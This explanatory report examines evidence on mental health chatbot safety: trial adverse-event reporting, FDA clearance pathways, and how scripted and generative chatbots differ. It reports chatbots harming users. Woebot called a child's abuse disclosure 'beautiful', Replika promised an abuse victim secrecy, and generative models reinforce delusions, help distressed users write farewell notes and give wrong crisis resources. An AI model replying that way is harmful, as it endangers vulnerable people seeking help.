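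In one of the studies of young people, nobody who completed the study had deteriorated in either group. When the researchers counted missing participants as deteriorated, the rate rose to 11% with the digital program but stayed at 0% in the control group. Participants also drop out of chatbot trials. *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, which covers 32 randomized trials of chatbots and other conversational programs, reports dropout ranging from none to 83%.

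Researchers also disagree about whether some worsening is a normal part of therapy, since examining painful thoughts can make a person feel worse for a while. Duggan and colleagues count deterioration as harm only if it lasts. Seventeen of the 32 trials of conversational programs had no follow-up after treatment ended, so their researchers couldn't have distinguished temporary worsening from lasting decline.

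### What can zero events show?

Serious events are much rarer than deterioration, so a small trial will often have none even if the product is dangerous. For example, if a serious event happens to 5% of a chatbot's users, the chance that all 35 users in a trial avoid it is 0.95^35, or about 17%.

The rule of three estimates the highest event rate that is still compatible with seeing no events. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no event in *n* independent users is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest compatible rate is the one that makes this chance 5%. That rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With no serious event among 35 users, the true rate could still be as high as about 8.6%. With none among 350 it could be 0.86%, and with none among 3,500 it could be 0.086%, or 86 serious events per 100,000 users.

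These limits assume that the researchers would have learned of every event. If participants volunteer only one event in five, the limit becomes five times as high.

| Users, with no serious event recorded | Highest plausible rate if staff learn of every event | Highest plausible rate if staff learn of one event in five |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8.6% | 43% |
| 350 | 0.86% | 4.3% |
| 3,500 | 0.086% | 0.43% |

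Nobody can calculate an upper limit on the rate of harm from a paper that doesn't mention harm, because the share of events that staff would have learned about is unknown and could be close to zero. Duggan and colleagues point out that there may have been no event, that there may have been one that nobody recognized or recorded, or that someone may have recorded one and left it out of the paper. If the researchers in the first Woebot trial had asked all 34 students in the chatbot group about serious events and found none, the upper limit would be about 9%.

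In *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, a review of 77 studies in which people with depression or bipolar disorder tracked their moods, only two studies explicitly reported that there had been no adverse events. Some statements that no adverse events occurred are also doubtful. Gómez Bergin and colleagues examined why people dropped out of the 17 trials that either stated that there were no adverse events or didn't mention them. Some of the reasons were adverse events or related to them, and some of those events were serious.

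Even with careful recording, small trials can miss increases in rare harms. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious events from one to two per 1,000 users. The 38 chatbot trials that Sohn and colleagues pooled for depression had 7,401 participants in total.

Hopewell and colleagues accept that single trials are usually too small and too short to estimate harms well, but note that reviewers can combine the data if each trial reports them properly. If about half of those 7,401 people used a chatbot, and every trial had checked for serious events and found none, the upper limit on the rate of such events would be roughly 0.08%. Better reporting could have provided this useful evidence about chatbots without enrolling anyone else.

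### What is known after release?

A product on the market can have far more users than any trial, so rare harms should eventually occur among them. But for a harm to be recorded, someone has to connect it with the product and report it.

In the US, the FDA keeps a public database of reports about medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. However, many mental health chatbots are wellness products, which offer help with stress or mood but don't claim to treat a disorder. The FDA generally doesn't enforce device requirements for low-risk wellness products, so their makers have little obligation to report. A doctor treating an overdose may not know that the patient used a chatbot, or may not think of it as a device. A low number of reports about such a product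 is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. Even for regulated devices, researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from the database, because nobody knows how many events went unreported.

App-store reviews have a different bias. They can reveal an offensive reply or a broken helpline link, but they come only from users who choose to write them, and someone with severe depression may delete the app instead.

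The company has the best data because it can usually keep a record of conversations, but it also decides what to publish. Taher and colleagues searched the web for the digital treatments in their review and found six that people could use. All six came with information about who should and shouldn't use them, but they found no evidence of ongoing safety review. Some companies may have done such reviews privately. Hall and colleagues conclude that adverse events from digital treatments have historically been poorly recorded, both in trials and after release.

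Woebot alone had about 1.5 million users over eight years without a publicly known disaster, which is some evidence that scripted chatbots are safe, especially in their wording. If Woebot showed a particular line to 1% of its users, 15,000 people would have read it. If that line had been cruel or dangerous and even one reader in 1,000 had complained publicly, there would have been 15 complaints. Wide use is therefore decent evidence that Woebot's library contained no outrageous replies. This argument depends on many people reading the same sentence, so it is much weaker for a chatbot that writes a new one each time.

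Wide use of a chatbot is poor evidence about whether it causes harms that look like ordinary illness. Suppose that 9% of Woebot's 1.5 million users would have become more depressed anyway, as in the self-guided app trial, and that the chatbot made another 1% worse. Those 15,000 people would be hard to distinguish from the 135,000 whose depression had worsened for other reasons.

The same is true of suicide. At roughly the US rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, about 210 of 1.5 million users would die by suicide each year. A chatbot that raised the risk by a tenth would add 21 deaths, but without a comparison group nobody could tell that it had caused any.

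The number of users also overstates exposure. In an observational study of 129 Wysa users, only a third were still using the app after two weeks.

User satisfaction doesn't rule out harm either. Duggan and colleagues describe the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which randomly assigned one member of each matched pair of delinquent young people to five years of supportive counseling. The participants and their parents said they appreciated the counselors. Thirty years later, researchers found no difference within 59% of the pairs. In the rest, the counseled member had done worse, with more early deaths, alcoholism, mental disorder and reoffending, and those who had received the most help did worst. The researchers could discover this only because the study had a comparison group and they followed up decades later.

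## What have regulators cleared, and on what evidence?

A company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell software in the US that it claims treats a psychiatric disorder, and the agency asks for better evidence than most chatbot trials produced. It has authorized several therapy programs after trials with hundreds of participants, in which researchers counted at least some adverse events. However, these programs deliver fixed lessons and exercises, and most are not chatbots. The FDA never cleared Woebot or Wysa, and it does not appear to have authorized any generative therapy product.

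### When does therapy software need permission?

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The maker's claims are the most obvious sign of that intention. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, notes that a product's design and distribution can also show it. A disclaimer such as "this is not therapy" therefore may not be enough to avoid regulation.

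The advisers met in November 2025. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) reports that FDA staff used simple examples to explain which apps need review. An app that sends daily motivational tips to promote general wellness isn't a device. An app that offers a daily coping skill to people diagnosed with anxiety may be one, but the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for it because the risk is low. An app that provides therapy for a specific psychiatric disorder needs review before it goes on sale.

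How much review a device needs depends on its class. Class I devices have the lowest risk, and most can go on sale without review. Class II devices have moderate risk and usually need 510(k) clearance, which is based on a comparison with an older device called the predicate. Class III devices have the highest risk and need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on such a comparison.

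A new type of device has no predicate, so it starts in class III even if it is fairly harmless. Through the De Novo process, the maker can ask the FDA to put the device in a lower class. If the agency agrees, later products can use that device as their predicate. The FDA must decide within 120 days, according to the Federal Register (2023), but it can take longer. Pear Therapeutics applied in May 2016 for reSET, a program for people with substance use disorders, and the FDA granted the request in 2017.

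### What the rule for therapy programs requires

The reSET decision created a new category, "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders", in section 882.5801 of the federal device regulations. The category, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* (2025), covers prescription-only programs that provide a computerized version of behavioral therapy for a specific condition, alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment.

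Devices in this category are class II and must meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. The maker must provide clinical data that describe a validated behavioral therapy for the disorder and validate that therapy as the device delivers it. The maker must also describe the software in detail, test it, analyze its hazards, and show that it implements the therapy effectively. The labels must warn that the program is not a standalone therapy and does not replace the patient's medication.

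These controls address three risks that the FDA identified when it reviewed reSET: the treatment might not work, so the patient gets worse; the software might fail and delay access to treatment; or the patient might use it incorrectly. The FDA did not list harmful or false replies as a risk, which makes sense because reviewers can read the program's lessons in advance.

The lessons in reSET are highly predictable. According to the FDA's decision summary, republished by the consulting firm Innolitics, the program has 61 therapy lessons, delivered mostly as text, on subjects such as refusing drugs and recognizing triggers. After most lessons, the patient answers multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. Questions answered incorrectly come back later, and the patient must answer each question correctly three times to finish.

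### What has the FDA authorized?

By November 2025, the FDA had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, including diagnostic tools, and it said in a briefing that none of them used AI. That claim is doubtful because the same briefing lists a category of software that helps diagnose autism in children, and when the FDA authorized the first such product in 2021, it described the software as based on machine learning. The claim does seem right for the therapy programs.

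In a presentation to the advisers, *FDA Perspective*, Scott (2025) listed six programs in the reSET category, for substance use disorders, opioid use disorder, insomnia, postpartum depression, major depression and generalized anxiety disorder. Three other products, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, came under a separate regulation. The list leaves out SleepioRx, an insomnia program that the FDA cleared in August 2024. The agency cleared Motivista, a program for people with schizophrenia, on July 30, 2026.

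The table compares the main trials of four products. The figures for Rejoyn and Motivista come from the FDA's clearance documents (FDA, 2024, 2026), and those for DaylightRx come from Big Health's *510(k) Summary*.

| Product and condition | People randomized | Comparison | Main result | Events judged related to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reSET, substance use disorders | 507 | Usual outpatient treatment | 29.7% abstinent in weeks 9–12, against 16.0% | None |
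| Rejoyn, major depression | 386 | Sham app with a memory task using shapes | 1.8 points more improvement on a 60-point scale, not statistically significant | None |
| DaylightRx, generalized anxiety disorder | 351 | Online information about anxiety | Anxiety 3.6 points lower on the 21-point GAD-7 | One "probably" related, 25 "possibly" related |
| Motivista, negative symptoms of schizophrenia | 457 | App designed to take up similar time | 2.6 points more improvement on a 36-point scale | Two brief psychotic episodes in one person, "possibly" related |

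Each trial enrolled several times as many people as the first Woebot trial, and in three of them the control group also had something digital to do. Their evidence of benefit is still uneven.

The reSET trial is hard to interpret because the two groups differed in more than the software. People given reSET had two hours less face-to-face therapy a week, which makes the result more impressive. But unlike the control group, they could also win prizes, usually worth about $1 and occasionally up to $100, for completing lessons and passing drug tests. Rewards for abstinence are an effective addiction treatment on their own, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the lessons. The FDA therefore cleared reSET only for use alongside a reward system.

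Rejoyn combines short CBT lessons with exercises in which the patient looks at faces and remembers the emotions they express. Its maker, Otsuka, planned to base the main result on people who had at least one session and one later assessment. Among those 354 people, the result missed the preset significance threshold of .049 (*P* = .0568). An analysis of all 386 people, with missing scores estimated, found a significant difference of 2.12 points (*P* = .0211). The two estimates are close, so Rejoyn probably has a small benefit, even though only one result was significant. By week 10, the difference in the smaller group had shrunk to about one point.

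Across all 386 people, Rejoyn's benefit over a sham app was 1.78 points on the PHQ-9. That is close to the benefit of about 1.5 points estimated earlier for scripted chatbots, and the sham app was a tougher comparison.

DaylightRx had a much larger effect on anxiety (*d* = 1.09) than scripted chatbots have had on average. Everyone in its trial had a diagnosed anxiety disorder, and the average starting score was about 16, so participants had more room to improve. Its maker, Big Health, reports that 71% of people given the program reached "remission" after 10 weeks, compared with 35% of the control group. But the company counted anyone an assessor rated as much or very much improved as being in remission, and researchers more often call that a response. Some of those people could still have had an anxiety disorder.

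### How well did these companies record harm?

The clearance documents contain more about harm than most papers on scripted chatbots do. Rejoyn's researchers asked participants about adverse events by phone or video. They also used criteria set in advance to count clinically important suicidality in both groups. During the six weeks of treatment, it occurred in 6 of 187 people given Rejoyn and 9 of 186 given the sham app. These figures can't rule out a modest increase in risk, but the early trials of Woebot and Tess lacked such figures.

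The DaylightRx summary lists more events but is less useful, because Big Health gives no equivalent figures for the control group. Readers can't tell whether the problems were more common with the program. Investigators considered one event, a worsening of panic attacks, "probably" related to the program. Events they considered "possibly" related included panic attacks in four people, symptoms of depression in five, and thoughts of death or suicide in three.

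Big Health also makes SleepioRx. In its trial, 336 adults with insomnia received either the program or online education about sleep habits. According to Innolitics, the evidence showed a significant improvement in insomnia and no reported adverse events. The lack of reported adverse events is a little surprising, because CBT for insomnia often restricts time in bed and makes people sleepier at first. DaylightRx may look less safe than SleepioRx mainly because its researchers recorded adverse events more fully.

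In the Motivista trial, the count of device-related events depended on who judged them. One man in the Motivista group had two short psychotic episodes. The investigator and medical monitor rated them "possibly related" to the app because of their timing, while the company rated them "not related" and attributed them to the normal course of the illness. Researchers also recorded suicidal thoughts or behavior after the start of treatment in 7 of 228 people with Motivista and 4 of 231 with the control app. If the app had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time, so the difference is not evidence of harm. But the company describes a "very low incidence" in both groups without mentioning that it was higher with Motivista. Companies write the public summaries of their own 510(k) applications, so readers have reason to look at the numbers separately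 from the conclusions.

The most worrying result comes from the reSET trial. Among the 108 people who mainly used opioids, 5.7% of those given reSET were abstinent at the end of treatment, compared with 15.9% of those given usual care (*P* = .04). This was one of five subgroups, and the reSET group had less therapy, so the program may not have been responsible. Still, the FDA excluded these patients from the program's approved use because of the result. The investigators had judged no adverse event to be device-related, and as in the British trial for personality disorder, the possible harm was visible only when the groups were compared.

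In these four trials and the SleepioRx trial, roughly 1,000 people were assigned to or used one of the programs, and investigators linked no serious adverse events to the programs. By the rule of three, the true rate of such events could be as high as about 0.3%, assuming the investigators learned of every serious event and judged its cause correctly. This limit is much tighter than any early chatbot trial could provide.

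This evidence applies only to the way people used these programs. Otsuka screened 1,034 people to enroll 386, and Motivista's maker, Click Therapeutics, screened 1,205 to enroll 457. The Motivista trial excluded anyone who had recently had suicidal thoughts with a method or intent. Everyone in it was also taking antipsychotic medication and had outpatient care, and the FDA cleared the program only for people in the same position. These results are for software used under a clinician's supervision, but a person who downloads a chatbot usually has no clinician involved.

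### Why a breakthrough designation is not a clearance

The FDA gives its Breakthrough Device designation, which Woebot Health received in 2021, to devices that could treat or diagnose a serious condition more effectively than existing options. The maker has to show that this is a reasonable expectation, which is far easier than showing that the device works. The designation doesn't give the maker permission to sell the device, though companies sometimes imply that it does.

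Wysa received an FDA Breakthrough Device designation in 2022 for a program for people with chronic pain, depression and anxiety, but neither Wysa nor Woebot Health had gained clearance as a result. Psychiatric Times (2025) reports that Motivista, then called CT-155, got its designation in January 2024. The FDA cleared it two and a half years later, after Click Therapeutics had finished a required trial that could have failed.

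### Could a generative chatbot use a scripted program as its predicate?

The 510(k) process looks like a legal procedure for applying one product's safety evidence to another. The FDA first asks whether the new product and its predicate have the same intended use. If they do, it asks whether any differences in technology raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the differences don't, the maker can use test data to show that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate. If they do, the maker has to use De Novo or premarket approval instead.

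The FDA has applied this test quite flexibly to therapy programs. Rejoyn, which is for depression, used the addiction program reSET as its predicate, and Motivista, which is for schizophrenia, used Rejoyn. The agency accepted that all three had the same intended use, computerized behavioral therapy for a psychiatric disorder. It also accepted differences in technology. reSET has a dashboard where clinicians can see a patient's cravings and drug use. Rejoyn has none, and its label warns that it does not monitor symptoms or send alerts. The FDA agreed that this difference raised no new questions, although it looks meaningful for safety.

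A company with a generative product could therefore make a respectable case. If it sold a prescription chatbot that delivers CBT for depression alongside a clinician's care, the product's intended use would match Rejoyn's almost word for word. The company could argue that the important question for both products is whether the treatment makes patients worse, and that a good trial can answer it.

The case against is stronger, mainly because of the hazards that the FDA already associates with generative products. Scott, whose division cleared Rejoyn and Motivista, gave the advisers three examples. A generative device might miss a crisis or respond to one badly, mistake the symptoms of a medical illness for a mental health problem, or give wrong therapeutic guidance because the model made something up. The possible harms included suicide and harm to others. Scott suggested controls for the first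 hazard, such as an escalation plan and automatic detection of emergencies, but put only a question mark in the space for controls on the other two.

None of these hazards is among the three risks identified for reSET, although wrong guidance is arguably just a form of ineffective treatment. Clinicians also have to check a scripted program for errors, but they can do this by reading it. The company behind a generative program has to estimate how often the model will produce a dangerous reply in conversations that nobody has had yet. This seems to be a different question of safety in the ordinary sense of the words, but the FDA has not ruled on it.

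The FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical LLM device that would be a standalone treatment for adults with major depression who had refused therapy. The reSET category covers only programs used alongside a clinician's treatment and requires a warning against standalone use, so a product meant to replace a therapist would probably fail to match its predicate, whatever technology it used.

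A hybrid would have a better chance if the language model only interpreted what users typed and people had written every reply. It would then differ from a scripted chatbot only in how it sorted users' messages. Even that design would be new for the FDA, since reSET and Rejoyn don't hold open conversations.

Even if the FDA accepted a scripted program as the predicate, the new product's maker could not use that program's trial results in place of its own. The special controls require clinical data on the therapy as each device delivers it, which is why Rejoyn, DaylightRx, SleepioRx and Motivista each had their own randomized trials. A predicate saves a maker of therapy software from having to establish a new category, but the maker must still show that the product works.

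In one case, reSET, the FDA did accept a trial of one version of a product as evidence for another. The trial tested an older desktop version, mostly in clinics, rather than the phone app that Pear Therapeutics wanted to sell. The agency relied on a side-by-side comparison showing that the two versions had equivalent content. This was reasonable because the lessons were fixed, so all of the text could be checked. A company that replaces one language model with another can compare samples of their replies, but it has no complete text to check.

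The first generative therapy device to get through De Novo could serve as the predicate for later ones. The FDA would then have to decide how similar two language models must be for a later product to qualify.

### Has the FDA authorized a generative therapy device?

MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported in the second half of 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative one. Its source was a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. There is no sign that the FDA had authorized a generative device for mental health by early December 2026.

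Some generative tools have breakthrough designations, including ones that draft reports on chest X-rays. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices in August 2026 and has listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices for the current fiscal year. Until that guidance appears, many companies seem to prefer products that don't need its permission. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive.

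### What can a company offer without clearance?

The easiest way to avoid review is to make a weaker claim and sell the app as a wellness product. In January 2026, the FDA loosened some of the limits in its policy on these products, mainly for wearable sensors. According to Levy Friedman, the FDA has not changed how it regulates AI and software that count as medical devices.

The wellness exemption makes sense for many products, such as breathing timers, that don't need randomized trials. It works less well for a chatbot that can discuss anything. Two companies could sell identical software, one for "stress" and the other for generalized anxiety disorder, and only the second would need clearance. People with severe anxiety might use either, and a dangerous reply would be just as dangerous in both. The FDA can consider a product's design as well as its advertising, and Sidley reports that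 the agency plans to focus on uses with a higher potential for harm. But general-purpose assistants are mostly outside its authority, even though many people use them for support.

The policy also affects the evidence, because only companies that seek clearance have to run trials and count adverse events. This may partly explain why a few prescription programs have better safety data than chatbots with millions of users.

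A newer FDA pilot, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), lets some companies offer devices without the usual premarket authorization while they collect data on how patients do. It covers several groups of conditions, including depression and anxiety. Like a breakthrough designation, participation in the pilot is not a clearance. MedTech Dive reports that the participants include Limbic, which provides CBT through phone calls with an AI voice agent. So a generative product can now reach US patients as treatment, with the FDA's knowledge, before the agency has decided that it is safe and effective.

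State law can be stricter. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals can use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as keeping records. They can't let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care, while Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human.

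The Illinois law defines AI broadly enough that it might cover a scripted chatbot that uses machine learning to sort messages, even if no model composes the replies. It also allows self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so whether a product is covered again depends largely on what it is claimed to do. It is unclear how such laws would apply to a product with FDA clearance, or whether they will last. AGG's *Paranoid Android*, a law firm bulletin, notes that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 calling for a national AI policy, but that an executive order can't create regulations by itself.

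### How do the UK and Germany compare?

Regulators in the UK and the European Union also start from the maker's claimed purpose. In both places, makers of class I devices can generally declare that their own products meet the rules, while devices in higher classes need a check by an approved outside organization. The UK still puts a lot of software in class I. The EU's newer rules put software in class IIa or above if it provides information used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, although how this applies to software that delivers therapy directly is debatable.

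Neither system has a predicate process like the American one. But a maker in the EU can use clinical data from another device if it shows that the two are equivalent, which requires similar software algorithms, among other technical characteristics. A maker would have trouble showing this for a language model and a decision tree. The EU rule therefore addresses more directly than the American one whether evidence from a scripted chatbot applies to a generative one, and under the EU rule it probably doesn't.

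Both countries also separate permission to sell a product from the decision to pay for it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which products to use. In 2023 it conditionally recommended several digital therapies for depression and anxiety, to be used with clinician support while the service collected more evidence. In Germany, doctors can prescribe apps from an official directory, and public health insurers pay for them. The maker has to show that its app improves patients' health or care, but an app with promising early data can get a provisional listing, usually for a year, while the maker runs a trial. The provisional listing resembles TEMPO, except that a German app must meet the EU's device rules before it enters the directory.

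## Which safety properties depended on scripted replies?

People wrote all of a scripted chatbot's replies in advance, so it could never send a sentence that nobody had checked. Several other safety properties also depended on prewritten replies, and generative chatbots have only partial substitutes for most of them. But scripting never guaranteed that a reply would suit the user's message. In the best-known failure of a scripted chatbot, the replies were wrong for that conversation but would have been harmless in another.

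### How much of a chatbot can people check?

CBS News reported that writers at Woebot Health drafted questions and answers and revised them in weekly video sessions before programmers turned them into code. Wysa's scientific advisory board approved all of the app's content and tools, according to *An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being*.

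Suppose a scripted chatbot has 2,000 replies. At 30 seconds each, a clinician could read them all in about 17 hours. If any of five replies can follow each one, there are 10,000 pairs of consecutive replies, which the clinician could read in about two weeks of work.

Nobody could read every possible conversation, though, so nobody can test even a scripted chatbot in every context. Five possible replies at each of 20 turns make 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>14</sup>, conversations. Reading one per second would take about three million years, even without counting the different things users might type. But the clinician can be sure that every sentence the chatbot sends comes from the 2,000 replies. The only exception is that some chatbots, including Woebot, insert the user's own words into prewritten sentences.

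A generative chatbot offers no such guarantee. If a model had two plausible choices for each word of a 50-word reply, it could write about 10<sup>15</sup> different replies to a single message, which is ten times the number of entire conversations in the scripted example.

Developers of generative chatbots therefore have to test samples of replies. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that simulates conversations with users who may be suicidal and assesses how well the chatbot responds. Tests like this can show that dangerous replies are rare, but not that they never happen. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent replies without a dangerous one are still compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, about 2% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one dangerous reply. This estimate holds only if the simulated users write like real ones.

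### Limits on what the chatbot can discuss

A scripted chatbot can't give advice outside its program. If nobody wrote a line recommending a dose of medication, no user can get one, however they ask. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped design Tessa, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that the original version "couldn't go off the rails". This limit doesn't protect users from bad advice that a writer puts in the script.

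Generative software can go beyond its purpose even if its maker's claims stay the same. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) gives the example of an app that tells users whether the literature reports an interaction between an herb and a drug. A generative version might also direct the user to take a different combination, which is treatment advice.

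Developers use guardrails to make unsuitable replies less likely to reach users. *AI at Woebot Health* (Gallagher and Srinivasan, 2023) lists several that the company used in its research on LLMs. Its software checked users' messages for concerning language before passing them to the model, identified off-topic messages, limited the number of turns, and checked the model's output. But the output check has to judge sentences that nobody has seen before, so it can make mistakes too.

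Scripting also prevents a chatbot from elaborating on a user's false or self-destructive belief. If a user writes that the neighbors are sending them messages through the television, a scripted chatbot can't suggest what the messages mean or who else might be involved, because it has no lines about the neighbors. It might reply with vague sympathy, which could sound like agreement but wouldn't add detail to the belief. The lack of relevant lines also prevents it from discussing the belief skillfully. A generative chatbot can elaborate on the belief or discuss it skillfully.

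Developers mainly rely on training to stop models from encouraging delusional beliefs, and they seem to be getting better at it. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that in more than 50,000 conversations simulated by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help apparently distressed users with tasks such as writing a farewell note, which a scripted therapy chatbot could not do.

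### Repeatable replies, stable versions and audit trails

Whenever a scripted chatbot gives a message a given label at a given point in the conversation, it sends the same reply or picks one from the same short list. If it passes a test today, it will therefore pass it tomorrow, unless someone changes the product. Wysa's *Conversational AI for Mental Health* (2023) argues that generative AI is hard to test for clinical safety because it produces different text each time.

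Developers can make a generative chatbot's replies more repeatable by having the software always pick the most likely next word. But one extra word from the user, or a different earlier conversation, can still change the reply, and repeatability does not prevent bad replies.

Whether a chatbot stays as it was tested depends partly on how much control the company has over changes. Scripted products changed too, and Woebot Health said it retrained its models when necessary. But a script changes only when someone edits it, and the company can list every changed line.

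Many generative products run on another company's model. The FDA notes that a medical device's maker may have very limited control over such a model but is still responsible for the device's safety.

*An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, Babb and colleagues, 2025) shows how much replies can change. The researchers told general-purpose chatbots about a suicidal friend and asked for advice in spring 2023, then repeated the prompts in summer 2024. In the first round, only one of three chatbots mentioned 988, the US crisis number. In the second, the replies were more comprehensive and put more emphasis on 988. The replies had improved, but the 2023 results no longer described what users would see. A maker can reduce this problem by running its own copy of a model or paying for access to a fixed version, and repeating its tests before any change.

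Scripted and generative chatbots can both log every word of a conversation, but a scripted chatbot can also log the label its software gave each message and the rule that selected each reply. If something goes wrong, an investigator can tell whether the software misclassified the message or the reply was badly written, and an editor can remove a bad reply for every user at once.

The record for a generative chatbot can include the instructions, the conversation so far, the version of the model and its reply, but it doesn't show why the model produced that reply. Adding an instruction or retraining the model may make a similar reply less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

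### Treatment manuals and crisis messages

Scripting also helps a chatbot follow a therapy manual. Clinicians can compare the scripted lines with the manual before release, and the decision tree keeps the steps in order, so the user looks at the evidence for a thought before rewriting it. Woebot Health argued that mainly rule-based systems could therefore reproduce good treatment more reliably. For a generative chatbot, developers can train the model on examples of good therapy and ask clinicians to rate samples of its conversations. The ratings show how closely the model usually follows the manual, but the model may still depart from it in any given conversation.

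A fixed crisis message is the easiest of these properties to keep. Wysa used AI to help detect suicidal thoughts in messages, but then followed a fixed, clinician-approved procedure that offered helplines and a way to work on a safety plan. Staff can check the phone numbers in such a message in advance.

When a model writes the crisis message, the details may be wrong. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, describes a test of 29 general-purpose and mental health chatbots. Most offered emergency resources when a user seemed suicidal, but they often couldn't give accurate information about those resources.

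A generative chatbot can avoid this mistake by switching to prewritten text in a crisis, which would make it a hybrid, but this helps only if the software detects the crisis. The switch also needs careful design. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, cites research in which guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments.

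### What happened when scripted chatbots misunderstood

The case study *2.3.1 Safety* recounts a December 2018 test by the BBC reporter Geoff White of how Woebot and Wysa responded to disclosures of child sexual abuse. White wrote to Woebot posing as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Woebot said it was sorry, then added that "it also shows me how much you care about connection", which it called "really kind of beautiful". When White added that the child was scared, Woebot suggested rewriting the negative thought to make it more balanced.

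White then changed the message to say the child was worried about being pressured into sex. Woebot's reply mentioned a "magic dial" for adjusting anxiety to a healthy level. Neither Woebot nor Wysa told the apparent victim to seek emergency help. Both also missed signs of eating disorders and drug use.

Woebot's writers presumably meant the line about connection for someone upset about a friendship or a breakup, to whom it might have been kind. The advice to rewrite the thought is ordinary CBT, but it is meant for thoughts that may be distorted. This child correctly judged that they were in danger, and the exercise encouraged them to doubt it. Neither checking each sentence in advance nor following the manual could prevent this.

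England's Children's Commissioner said the chatbots were not "fit for purpose" for children and young people. A National Health Service trust in London had been recommending Wysa for children's mental health, reportedly after trying it with staff and young people. The trust promised further testing. Woebot's makers updated the software and added a check that users were over 18.

Touchkin, Wysa's maker, also promised an update, but said it could ensure that Wysa did not increase the risk of self-harm "even when it misclassifies user responses". That defense is narrow, because a reply that doesn't make self-harm more likely can still leave a child with an abuser.

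Wysa had a method for making mistakes less harmful. In Olsen's *Q&A*, an interview for the trade site MobiHealthNews, co-founder Ramakant Vempati says the company kept a set of messages that it knew its software would never interpret correctly. Staff tested every new script on these messages, and clinicians judged whether the replies were appropriate. If a reply might do harm, Wysa says, the team wrote a safer one.

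This was an advantage of scripting, because the team could see exactly what reply a misunderstood user would receive. But it worked only for the kinds of misunderstanding the team had collected, which did not cover the BBC's first message, even though its meaning was obvious.

Researchers cited in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* say such failures happen partly because chatbots can't put users' cues in context and don't remember earlier conversations. LLMs are much better at using context, so they should make this kind of mistake less often.

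A later study suggests that scripted and generative chatbots fail in different ways. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty (2025) asked eight professionals, including therapists, social workers and a crisis-line volunteer, to test Wysa and the generative companion app Replika. Many posed as people at risk. Those who hinted at suicide felt they had to be quite direct before either chatbot recognized a crisis.

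Participants described Wysa's replies as generic and scripted. When a social worker disclosed abuse, Wysa offered a grounding exercise, which is meant to calm someone by drawing their attention to the present. Replika assured a participant posing as a victim of domestic abuse that nobody would ever find out about their messages. That promise could be dangerous, since abusers often search their victims' phones.

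The study was small, and Replika is sold as a companion rather than a therapy product. One participant thought Wysa was bad and Replika worse, while another preferred Replika because it seemed more human. Average trust scores for the two chatbots did not differ significantly.

The figures from larger tests don't separate scripted chatbots from generative ones, so they don't show how often scripted ones fail. *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses* tested seven programs, including Woebot, Wysa, ChatGPT and Siri, with depressive messages, and 38 of the 272 replies (14%) were irrelevant. Another review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reports that 48.28% of the chatbot apps in one audit failed entirely to direct suicidal users to emergency services. This appears to be the test of 29 chatbots described above, in which case 14 failed.

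Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, a May 2026 assessment, rated Wysa an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers. By then, Wysa combined generative AI with its fixed framework, so we can't use the rating to judge scripted replies alone.

### What did not depend on scripting?

Crisis detection examines the user's message, so it can work or fail the same way whether a person or a model writes the reply. In *Barriers and Facilitators*, 21 of the 27 studies of LLM-based chatbots reported inadequate crisis detection. The studies differed widely in size and method, so this count is not an estimate of the share of chatbots with the problem.

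Screening doesn't depend on scripting either. A company can ask about age, diagnosis or recent suicide attempts before letting people use either kind of chatbot, or it can choose not to. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* describes a rule-based chatbot that people could use anonymously and without logging in.

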